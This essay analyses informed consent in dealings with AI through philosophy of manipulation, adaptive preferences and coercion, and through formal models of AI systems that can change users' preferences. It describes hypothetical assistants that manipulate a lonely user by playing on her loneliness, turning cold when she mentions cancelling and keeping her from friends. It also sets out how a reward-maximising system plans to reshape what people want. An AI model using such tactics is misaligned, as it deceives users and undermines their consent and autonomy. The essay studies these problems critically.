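# Manipulated preferences, lost alternatives and informed consent in dealings with AI

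## What valid consent requires and where AI comes in

Consent is permission for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Patients consent to operations, tenants to inspections, customers to monthly charges. Most of the theory comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how, during the 20th century, a requirement of informed consent replaced an older trust that the doctor knows best. People now also agree to things with, through or because of AI systems, as when they take a chatbot's advice, accept new terms for a companion app, or let a program act on their computer. An AI system can change what its user wants, become hard to do without, or become the only tolerable option left. In all of these cases the user may still say yes, but it is unclear what that yes permits.

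### What consent does

*Flawed Consent*, an outline of the philosophical problem, quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's 1996 remark that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". The same act, such as a visitor taking an ornament from a shelf, may or may not wrong the owner, depending on what the owner agreed to. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty describes valid consent as consent that successfully releases someone from a duty. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the everyday examples of a dentist pulling an infected tooth and a broker selling a client's shares, both of which would violate someone's rights without permission.

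Permission covers an action only as it was described. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to any other touching. This matters a good deal for software, where a user may agree to "service improvement" or ask a program to tidy an inbox, and either description fits thousands of different acts.

### The conditions

Dougherty reports a common view in bioethics that valid consent has five conditions. The person must have the capacity to decide, the other party must disclose the relevant facts, and the person must understand them. The person must also agree voluntarily and actually give consent. It is not enough that they would have given it.

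Dougherty's invented cases show how consent can be invalid. A physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes people think less clearly and worry less about risk, and the patient then agrees to an operation. Another physician doesn't mention that removing the prostate will cause sterility, and a patient unwilling to become sterile signs the form. An officer threatens an unjustly arrested protester with prison unless the protester joins a research study. The sedative reduces capacity, the silence is a failure of disclosure and the threat removes voluntariness, but Dougherty explains all three with a single principle. Someone who owes a person help with a decision cannot appeal to that person's choice as a justification if the failure to help explains the choice. The fault can therefore lie in how the party asking for consent behaved beforehand, and not only in the mind of the person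 who agrees. This matters for AI because the company that asks for a user's agreement has often also built the system that shaped the user's decision.

People often don't understand what has been disclosed to them. Many participants in clinical trials don't realize that they might receive a placebo, even after a plain explanation. Some philosophers conclude that their consent is invalid. Others think participants need only a rudimentary idea of what they are consenting to, as long as the researchers took reasonable steps to explain the risks and alternatives. Dougherty holds that inadequate disclosure and inadequate understanding can each invalidate consent on their own. If valid consent required people to understand everything in a contract, hardly anyone would validly consent to online terms of service.

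According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical consent must be expressed outwardly, but not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe can be enough. Such silence counts because patients and nurses share a convention about what it means. It is much less clear that users share such a convention with a company that switches on a setting by default.

Voluntariness is probably the condition that AI strains most. Persuasion openly influences a person through reasons and evidence they can assess, manipulation bypasses or subverts their judgement, and coercion restricts their acceptable alternatives. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, draw similar distinctions, though accounts differ on whether manipulation has to be hidden, intended or harmful. These distinctions are hard to apply. In their example, an AI agent that tells someone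 to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk may be supporting that person, but the same prompt may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. Outside medicine, more things count as undermining voluntariness. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, includes undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage along with coercion.

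Voluntariness comes in degrees, since a threat of greater harm controls a person more strongly, and the degree that consent requires rises with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the factors that raise the standard: the risk of the intervention, its impact on the person's life, how private and how controversial the matter is, and how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. A nurse drawing blood needs little more than an outstretched arm, while a surgeon needs much more. Conflicts of interest also matter with AI, since an assistant that advises its user on whether to keep paying the company behind it has a severe conflict of interest.

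### Endorsement, satisfaction and acceptance

Endorsement, a person's approval of a choice or preference when asked or on reflection, can exist without valid consent. Richard Pettigrew argues for this in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Pettigrew imagines a host who grew up in a family that punished any wish of the host's own, and who offers a guest an ornament out of extreme altruism. The preference is genuine, and the host endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew still thinks the guest does something wrong by taking the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if the host had never offered it. Philosophers call a preference that forms in response to limited options or social pressure an adaptive preference.

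People also commonly give valid consent to things they don't endorse. A tenant with several decent flats to choose from may sign a lease while thinking the rent is outrageous, and the landlord is still entitled to collect it.

Satisfaction is weaker evidence of valid consent than endorsement. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability* that a coerced user may state a decision firmly, and that a user who has gradually handed over their judgement to an AI system may be entirely content. They write that both cases "present as consent". They would look instead at how the person reached the decision: whether they had real alternatives, whether the reasons were their own and whether they could have disagreed.

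Clicking to accept is the weakest evidence of valid consent. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on their computers, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% caught the one clearly dangerous command they were asked to approve in each session. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the result is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

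### Four kinds of agreement

Agreements that involve AI differ in who receives the permission and in what it allows them to do.

Accepting an AI's recommendation is not, strictly speaking, consent. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to start running has released nobody from a duty. But much advice leads to a purchase or a contract, and any flaw in the advice then affects real consent, usually given to a seller. Such advice could become very wide-ranging. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to turn to assistants as counsellors and companions, and even for help choosing their life goals.

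People who agree to a service's terms so they can keep using it give a permission to the company that runs it. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people on its consumer plans choose whether the company could use their conversations to improve its models, with a five-year retention period for those who agree. Users can change the setting at any time. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that consent to AI training is problematic even when people know what is happening. One problem is scope, because nobody can foresee everything a model might produce from their data. A voice actor may license recordings for audiobooks, and the model trained on them could then imitate the actor making political endorsements. Another problem is time, because it is very hard to remove what a model has already learned when a person withdraws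 consent.

A user who approves an action that an AI agent proposes is authorising something more specific, such as sending a file or booking a table, but often can't see what the approval covers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how approving one step at a time can also fail, because a series of individually acceptable actions can complete something the user had ruled out. Users also can't always take an approval back. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to another restaurant while the first one still has the address. Asking for approval more often doesn't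 necessarily solve these problems, since people tend to grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, as Michael and Roesner note in their survey of permission systems, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026).

Finally, a person may give consent to a third party through an AI that explains what is proposed or asks for permission. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2024) considers a hospital that uses a language model to take patients through the consent process before surgery. The patient gives permission to the surgeon, and the AI is only a go-between. Surgeons already delegate much of this work to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. Allen and colleagues conclude that in some situations the benefits of a language model could far outweigh those of current practice. AI can therefore also repair consent, at least by informing patients better. But the patient's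 choice stays free only if the model explains the operation without steering the patient towards it.

### One agreement, three histories

Suppose a woman has used an AI assistant every day for a year, for work and companionship. The firm that runs it raises the price and asks to use her conversations for training. She is a capable adult, the firm describes both changes accurately, and she clicks to agree.

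Her click accepts a higher price and gives permission to train. The price is easy to understand, and she can cancel next month. The permission to train is open-ended and hard to undo, for the reasons Pistilli and Trevelin give, and a year of talking to the assistant for company has probably left some very private things in the record. If the standard for consent rises with privacy and impact, her agreement might be good enough for the price but not for the training.

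In version one, she had meant to refuse, but the assistant talked her into agreeing over several conversations. If it explained what the new price would buy, accurately and in a way she could check, this was persuasion and her consent stands. If it played on her loneliness, or kept hinting that a loyal friend would stay, this was manipulation, and it is doubtful whether she agreed voluntarily. If it gave her a false picture of the deal, it is also doubtful whether she understood what she was agreeing to. This may be preference manipulation, which changes what a person wants rather than what they believe. She might then sincerely endorse the agreement, but her endorsement would also be a result of the manipulation. Dougherty's principle also counts against the firm here, because the firm's own product interfered with the decision it now relies on.

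In version two, nobody talks her into anything, but she has become dependent on the assistant, and stopping would leave her without abilities, comfort or relationships that its use has displaced. Daily use alone doesn't establish dependence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, judges dependence by what becomes secondary to use, such as sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. In her case, she might have stopped drafting her own reports and let her friendships lapse. Whether her consent is voluntary is again in doubt, this time because refusing would hurt. Her capacity to consent may also be in doubt if she can no longer weigh a decision like this one without asking the assistant. But dependence doesn't by itself remove capacity, since many people who depend on their morning coffee can still consent to its price.

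In version three, she has no acceptable alternative left. Her employer has built her job around the assistant, the rival services have closed, and refusing would mean losing her work. Her outside option is what she would have if she refused, and an outside-option collapse is a fall in that option so large that refusing is no longer acceptable to her. Her capacity and understanding are intact, and nobody has manipulated her. Only voluntariness is in doubt, because of her circumstances, though philosophers dispute whether a lack of decent options invalidates consent by itself.

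A clearer notice from the firm would not help in any of these versions, since the notice was already accurate. Asking her how she feels about the deal could easily mislead, because she would probably sound happiest after being manipulated and angriest in version three, where her own judgement is working best.

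## Theory: consent given on preferences that someone else has shaped

In the first version of the woman's story, her assistant talked her into the new terms over several conversations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most medical ethicists think that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. The disagreement matters because the main accounts of manipulation differ on what is wrong with her agreement, and so on how to remedy it. The case is harder if nobody tricked or pressed her, but she wants different things than she did a year ago and, on reflection, is glad of the change.

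### What counts as manipulation

The encyclopedia's running example is Irving, who wants to change Tonya's plans and has already tried giving her reasons. He could exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or threaten to sulk. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

One account holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can think about every one of them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that the target couldn't easily notice. This fits a lot of software but not a teenager who nags for a phone, since the teenager isn't hiding anything. Counting all non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, since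 it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

If the problem is that the influence was hidden, the woman's consent is defective because she had no chance to weigh it, and telling her about it might repair her consent. A note saying that the firm picks certain messages because they keep lonely users subscribed would at least give her that chance.

Another account, which Robert Noggle put forward in 1996, treats manipulation as trickery. He argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational jealousy. On this account, accurate disclosure is not enough for consent. A firm could describe a price rise correctly and still trick a user by making her feel guilty towards a computer program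 or by keeping her attention on the chat history she would lose.

On a third account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a physician who makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug would be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. The harder it is to say no, the more this kind of pressure seems to weaken consent. Disclosure doesn't help, because the patient already knows about the pressure. An AI assistant that turns cold when its user mentions cancelling behaves much like this physician, and the coldness might affect someone more if they have few people to talk to.

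Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, because neither covers every case alone. Noggle has since proposed that both work by inducing mistakes, with pressure leading people to choose against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. Anne Barnhill probably gives the most useful advice here, which is that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

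Defenders of steering often point out that somebody has to present the options in some order. A surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear "90% survival" than "10% fatality". An AI assistant also has to put something at the top of its answer. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a man on a packed subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. He isn't excused for doing that just because some bumping was inevitable.

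### Manipulation without intent

Philosophers developed most of these accounts with people in mind. Irving wants something from Tonya, but it is less obvious that an assistant wants anything from its user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase purchases or time spent. Such an algorithm could easily settle on messages that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them.

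Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the question into four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram from the system's actions to its reward and see whether any path passes through the user's behaviour or state of mind. Such a path exists for a recommender whose reward builds up over weeks, because the posts it shows today change the user, which affects what they click on tomorrow. But an incentive doesn't always lead to manipulation, since a poorly trained system may never discover the strategy that would raise its reward. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a language model can pick up manipulative lines from the novels in its training data without any reward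 for using them.

Carroll and colleagues define intent functionally. A system intends a behaviour if it makes sense to see the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective, which implies nothing about consciousness. One test they consider is whether the system adapts when its actions start to have different effects. If an assistant switched to flattery after appeals to loneliness stopped keeping users, that would be some evidence that keeping users was its objective. Researchers have no agreed way of measuring intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would also cover a system that hit on a manipulative message once, by chance, while exploring.

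They think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it has been coerced. This division seems too simple, because nagging and guilt trips work in the open and leave every option available, so they are neither persuasion nor coercion. It is also unclear what has to stay hidden, since a user may know that she is talking to an AI but not what its makers trained it to achieve.

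Judging whether a system has harmed someone by shaping her preferences requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the person as she was before, every change looks like damage, including learning something from the news. The alternative is to compare her with how she would have developed without the system, but then somebody has to decide whether she would have used a rival's product or no product at all.

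So a system without a human-like mind can still manipulate, at least if functional intent is enough. If a system lacks even functional intent, philosophers could drop the requirement of intent, deny that the influence is manipulation, or call it manipulation in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's proposal seems to suit software best. On his view, manipulators disregard whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the target, which describes a design team that tests only for retention fairly well.

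Intent matters less to consent, though, than it might seem from the debate. A patient sedated by mistake is just as muddled as one sedated deliberately. Dougherty's principle about failing to help someone decide likewise counts against the firm whether or not anyone meant its product to mislead the woman or wear her down. Intent matters more to how much blame the firm deserves.

### Sour grapes

In the harder case, the preference is the woman's own and she approves of it. Philosophers have mostly approached such cases through adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes, decides they must be sour and stops wanting them. The fox's preference changed because the grapes were out of reach, and Elster thought that such changes undermine autonomy. He contrasted them with "character planning", in which a person sees the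 limits of their situation and deliberately learns to want what they can have.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster failed to separate adaptive preferences from character planning. Elster called the fox's change purely causal, but character planning has causes too. The fox's change is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. Elster also suggested that in character planning, a person's higher-order preferences, the ones about what to want, shape their other preferences. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants, but that higher-order wish is the preference that looks implanted.

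Colburn's own view is that autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. This requires that the person would endorse her values if she reflected on them, and that her reflection would be independent. Covert influence removes that independence. An influence is covert, in Colburn's sense, if it must stay hidden to explain what the person wants. The fox can't think "I believe the grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and keep the belief on that basis. Similarly, if a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, viewers who find out may still want ice cream, but they then need another reason for wanting it or come to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

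This suggests a practical test for assistants. Suppose the woman renewed partly because the assistant had asked after her sister, and she then learns that the firm schedules such questions for the week before renewal. If she doesn't mind and gives other reasons for staying, her preference passes the test. If she feels cheated and wants to leave, the influence probably depended on her not knowing about the schedule.

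However, the test misses some cases. A user may know that a company designed its companion app to keep people talking, and still be influenced by that design. Her preference might also survive disclosure because the influence changed her so deeply. Colburn claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, and leaves open whether that absence is enough.

### Unjust histories

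Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that endorsing a preference can't settle whether consent based on it is valid, even when nothing is hidden. Enoch holds that consent matters because autonomy does, and divides autonomy into two values. Sovereignty is having the last word on one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living by one's own deep commitments. Someone who acts on an adaptive preference still has the last word, so any loss of autonomy must be a loss of non-alienation.

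Enoch first narrows the category of adaptive preferences. A teenager wants above all to be a composer, learns that she lacks the talent, and chooses philosophy over law. If she had always ranked philosophy above law, her preferences have not adapted. She has an adaptive preference only if she now prefers philosophy to music, and would do so even if a musical career opened up again. Giving up an option because it has become too expensive doesn't count as adaptation either. On this definition, many people who spend their evenings with a chatbot have no adaptive preference. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, may choose the chatbot as the best remaining option but still prefer to see them.

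Enoch thinks true adaptive preferences tend to be somewhat irrational, because they respond to the benefits of wanting something and not to the merits of the thing itself. Having one is like believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered money for the belief. But this irrationality doesn't make the preferences any less the person's own, and adapting can be a sensible way to cope.

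Enoch considers a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wants this, wants to want it, and so on at every higher level. If endorsing a preference were enough to make it autonomous, the most thoroughly oppressed person would also be among the most autonomous. The content of the preference isn't the problem, because another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, in a place where nobody expects it of her, and someone could use unjust means to give a person admirable preferences.

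Enoch therefore looks to a preference's history. A preference is less than autonomous if unjust conditions, ones that violate the person's own rights, shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's change of heart passes this test, but it would fail if Aesop had stolen grapes that the fox had a right to. But injustice can cause a preference without making it less autonomous, as when a kidnapping victim spends years in a room with a piano and comes out loving to play. Enoch admits to having no full account of which ways of shaping a preference count as appropriate. How much autonomy is lost depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

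Applied to AI, the criterion works well when a firm has lied to its users. The lie wronged them, and the preferences that resulted from it are suspect for that reason. The criterion works less well when a firm trained an assistant to retain users but told no lies. Enoch says that the injustice can't consist in the same assault on autonomy that it is supposed to explain, because the account would then be circular. So a complaint that the firm wronged people by reshaping what they want must identify some other wrong, such as a broken promise about privacy or an earlier interference with the user's choices.

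In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) replies that injustice can shape a preference without making it non-autonomous. In Pettigrew's example, a gay man in a homophobic society prizes self-sufficiency but can't fight his oppression alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value collective action, and he would now choose it even if he could win by himself. Oppression directly caused this preference, and collective action was his only effective option, so the preference meets Enoch's conditions for non-autonomy. Pettigrew is still reluctant to call the man's choices non-autonomous, and that seems right.

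Pettigrew also thinks Enoch's account is circular. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and its members might grow up with moderate preferences to match, so that everyone gets what they want. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences count, but on Enoch's view, whether they count depends on whether the society is oppressive. There may therefore be no fact of the matter about either question. A companion service that teaches people to want exactly the company it sells would raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Its users would be satisfied, but unless the service had wronged them in some separate way, we couldn't use Enoch's criterion to determine whether their satisfaction should count.

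### How the preference was formed

In the 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew still holds that unjust pressure matters, but adds that whether consent is effective depends on the mechanism by which the pressure shapes preferences. The host who offers a guest an ornament may have become self-denying as protection, since people who really have the preferences their society demands won't slip up and attract punishment. Another of Pettigrew's characters agrees to risky surgery after growing up where films, schools and parents all taught that only a working life has value. The mechanism there was a shortage of information, which led the patient first to believe that a life without work is worthless, and then to disvalue it in their own case. Pettigrew thinks consent is less than fully effective in both cases.

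By contrast, Pettigrew would count Holt's consent to a second child as fully effective. Holt never wanted children, but gives in to pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes childless people, and has a child. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Games that used to look dull and repetitive now look like part of building a bond. Pettigrew compares this with an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a mother-in-law, M., thinks her son's wife, D., lacks refinement but after careful reflection finds her "refreshingly simple". Both M. and Holt change their views by attending to the person or activity itself.

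The mechanisms differ in how much agency they leave the person. A threat of punishment leaves little freedom to decide whether to have the preference. An environment with little information may leave that freedom, but it takes away the resources for using it, such as other ways of thinking. Sustained attention leaves both the freedom and the resources, even when somebody had no right to force the encounter. Pettigrew presents this as a matter of degree, with involuntary hypnosis at the far end, where no agency is left.

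The view doesn't excuse what Holt's partner did. Holt agreed to the first child under pressure, and liking the result doesn't make that agreement valid. Only later consent can rest on the new preference. Similarly, a firm that pressured a customer into signing up couldn't justify doing so by showing that the customer is now happy.

The woman and her assistant could fit any of these patterns. Suppose the assistant turned curt whenever she mentioned an evening with friends and warm when she stayed in. If she came to prefer staying in because that kept things pleasant, the mechanism was sanction. A chatbot's curtness is a mild punishment compared with those an oppressive society imposes, but it might be enough to sway someone isolated. Suppose instead that she asked the assistant about everything, and in a year it never suggested that a club or a rival service might suit her better. She might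 conclude that people like her are happier this way, which would resemble the surgery patient's reasoning. In both cases her consent to the new terms looks weak, even if she gives it gladly.

Now suppose neither happened. She talked to it every day, found that she enjoyed thinking aloud, and came to value the habit for what it is. This looks like Holt's case, which suggests that her consent to the price stands. But Holt's child didn't decide what Holt would notice, whereas an assistant partly does, since it picks the topics, the tone and what to bring up again, and it may keep her attention on its best moments. Heavy use may also leave her wanting the conversations more without liking them more, which isn't the same as coming to see their merits. So under Pettigrew's test, a preference that grew out of attention gets the benefit of the doubt only if she could look at the whole experience,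 including the dull and irritating parts, and had something to compare it with.

Pettigrew's argument also covers only social pressure that arises from injustice. Whether a company's retention strategy counts as such pressure is an open question, and anyone who extends the argument to AI has to assume that the same mechanisms do the same damage in dealings with AI.

### Is there anything special about adaptive preferences?

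Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples are problematic, the reason must be some moral consideration other than the preferences being adaptive. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, answers that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, holds that many are perfectly rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. Enoch's hungry woman would approve of her preference, so Bruckner's test would count it as good, even though hers is the case that worries Enoch most.

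Dorsey seems largely right, but this changes little for consent, because Enoch already focuses on injustice and Pettigrew on the mechanism, and neither condemns a preference merely for having adapted. The woman's wants have surely adjusted to her assistant, so the practical question is what adjusted them.

A broader objection is that every preference has outside causes, so a history of influence can't disqualify any preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect a good deal of evidence for the premise. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Their stated preferences also shift depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options, so the act of asking partly creates the answer. Enoch and Pettigrew both accept that outside influence is universal, which is why they look for a particular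 kind of cause. The objection does defeat any attempt to find the woman's "real" preferences by subtracting the assistant's influence, because the preferences that remained would still have been shaped by her parents, her school and whatever she used before.

### When an AI system changes the standard for judging it

Computer scientists face the same problem in a sharper form, because they have to write down what a system should maximise. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The best policy has the highest expected total score.

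In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change as well. Their model adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The same evening can then earn different scores under different values of θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. They say a policy influences the person if her θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

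In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob originally scores each showing at −100 and wants it never to happen, even if he later becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he scores each showing at +100 and wants it always to happen. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each showing. The first showing subtracts 100 and the second adds it back, so from the third step onwards the total is higher if the system turns Bob into a believer.

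A milder example shows the structure while prejudging less about who is right. A user who is left alone in the evening reads, which she values at 3. Her assistant can influence her to chat with it instead. An evening of chatting is worth 1 under her original preferences and 4 under her altered ones. Suppose the altered preferences also lower the value of reading to 2.

| | She reads | She chats |
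|---|---|---|
| By her original preferences | 3 | 1 |
| By her altered preferences | 2 | 4 |

By her original preferences the influence is a loss of 2. But if each evening gets its score from the preferences she holds at the time, reading earns 3 and chatting earns 4, and the influence looks like a gain of 1. (This treats points from before and after the change as comparable, which is a large assumption.)

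If she still has her original preferences on the first evening of chatting, then over n evenings chatting scores a total of 1 + 4(n − 1), or 4n − 3, while reading scores 3n. The totals are equal at three evenings, so a system that maximises the total of the scores she gives each evening will change her preferences if it plans over four or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

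Making systems short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces users' trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next step will promote it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not.

### Why asking her afterwards can't settle it

A user's later approval does not show that the influence on her was legitimate. Suppose that after a month of chatting, the firm asks whether she is glad she changed. She compares 4 with 2 and says yes. Her answer is sincere, but it comes from the preferences that the influence produced, so she would have said yes whether or not the influence was legitimate. A more thorough change would make her more confident in that answer. If the firm could treat her answer as proof of valid consent, it would in effect be allowed to do anything to her that she ended up liking.

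Later approval is sometimes worth something. Suppose the numbers stay the same but the story changes. Left alone, a student scrolls through celebrity gossip, which he values at 3. A tutor gets him to work at algebra, which he values at 1 beforehand and at 4 once he has come to enjoy it. Most people would side with the student's later judgment. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's example, where the influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story. They conclude that the formal structure sometimes doesn't determine the right standard. People can later approve of both a good education and a successful manipulation, so their approval doesn't show which one took place.

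### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such situations. Each one either gives the system a reason to influence people in ways that seem wrong or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings.

Using a person's original preferences is the natural choice for anyone worried about manipulation, and it protects the woman who reads. It also holds people to their early preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even though he was bound to question them later. Original preferences can even favour changing the person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that optimises for his original preferences makes him a poet and keeps him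 one, even though each step scores −10 by his later preferences.

Letting the original preferences rule also conflicts with people's normal ability to withdraw consent. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, argues that a rule giving priority to present consent serves people best because it keeps them flexible and reduces mistakes about whether they consent. If the woman asked for nightly chats in January but in March wants them to stop, they should stop. The rule helps less if she says in March that they should continue, because it gives priority to her latest answer without establishing whether the firm influenced it.

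Judging by the final preferences has the opposite fault. It leaves out everything the person wanted earlier, so it rewards any change that ends in approval. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them. Recommenders that count clicks come closer to using the preferences held at the time, the standard that led to the problem with Bob.

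Unanimity over time is the most careful proposal. It permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. From the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be made better under one set of preferences without being made worse under another. In the reading example, this rules out the influence, which rates 1 under the original preferences, while doing nothing rates 3. It also rules out the algebra tutor, because the numbers are the same. And because every reachable set of preferences counts, a bizarre set that a system could induce, but never would, might be enough to rule out help that the person would welcome under every other set. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will often be the only policy left, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

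A designer could also judge the system by the preferences the user would have developed without it. But those may be no better, and the system could then never help her improve on them. A stricter standard would forbid the system to cause any departure from them. This would prevent influence altogether, but the system would usually have to do nothing. Finally, the designer could declare one set of preferences correct, but this assumes the moral judgement that the formal standard was supposed to supply.

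Another idea is to ask people beforehand whether they want their preferences to change. The reading woman might say that she doesn't want to become someone who chats every night, while the student might say that he would love to enjoy algebra. Their answers would distinguish two cases that look the same in the table. The 2024 model can't directly represent such preferences, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world, not moves from one set of preferences to another. The paper lists this as a limitation. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues had suggested a practical version, in which a platform asks users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and takes the answer into account. They noted that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of the answers, and that respecting some wishes may be ethically unacceptable.

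Preferences about preference change can also be products of influence. Friedman's obedient wife had such a preference, and Pettigrew describes how adaptation can cascade, so that a person first adapts what they want, then what they want to want, and so on. An assistant that spent a month telling the woman that curious people stay open to change might get her advance permission to change her preferences. Recording her wishes before she starts using it would help, though she would then be judging a life she hasn't tried, as Holt did. Kanwal and Tran propose governing the whole course of a person's preferences, which should stay coherent, reflectively endorsed, well grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. Reflective endorsement brings back the problem of asking afterwards, so the proposal depends heavily on the other conditions, and protection from manipulation requires an account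 of what manipulation is.

The scores also don't show how the change came about. One user might take up chatting because the assistant gradually stopped mentioning books, and another because a long conversation about a novel delighted her. Both could end up with exactly the scores in the table. On Pettigrew's view, the second user's consent is much stronger, but someone would have to look at the conversations to tell the two users apart.

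## Theory: consent given when refusing has become too costly

In the third version of the story, the woman accepts the new terms because she would lose her job if she refused. Nobody has manipulated her. Philosophers call this a "no choice" situation, although she could in principle refuse and look for other work. Some hold that her consent is valid unless somebody threatened her. Others think that a lack of acceptable alternatives can make consent less voluntary even without a threat.

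### Threats, offers and baselines

A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, as when a robber says "your money or your life". An offer proposes to make them better off if they accept, as when an employer says "work for me and I'll pay you". Both definitions need a point of comparison, which Robert Nozick called the baseline. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener traces much of the modern debate to Nozick's 1969 article on coercion.

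Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. The two usually match. People normally expect not to be shot, for example, and they also have a right not to be. The baselines differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline but a threat relative to the moral one. Nozick's rule was that when the baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

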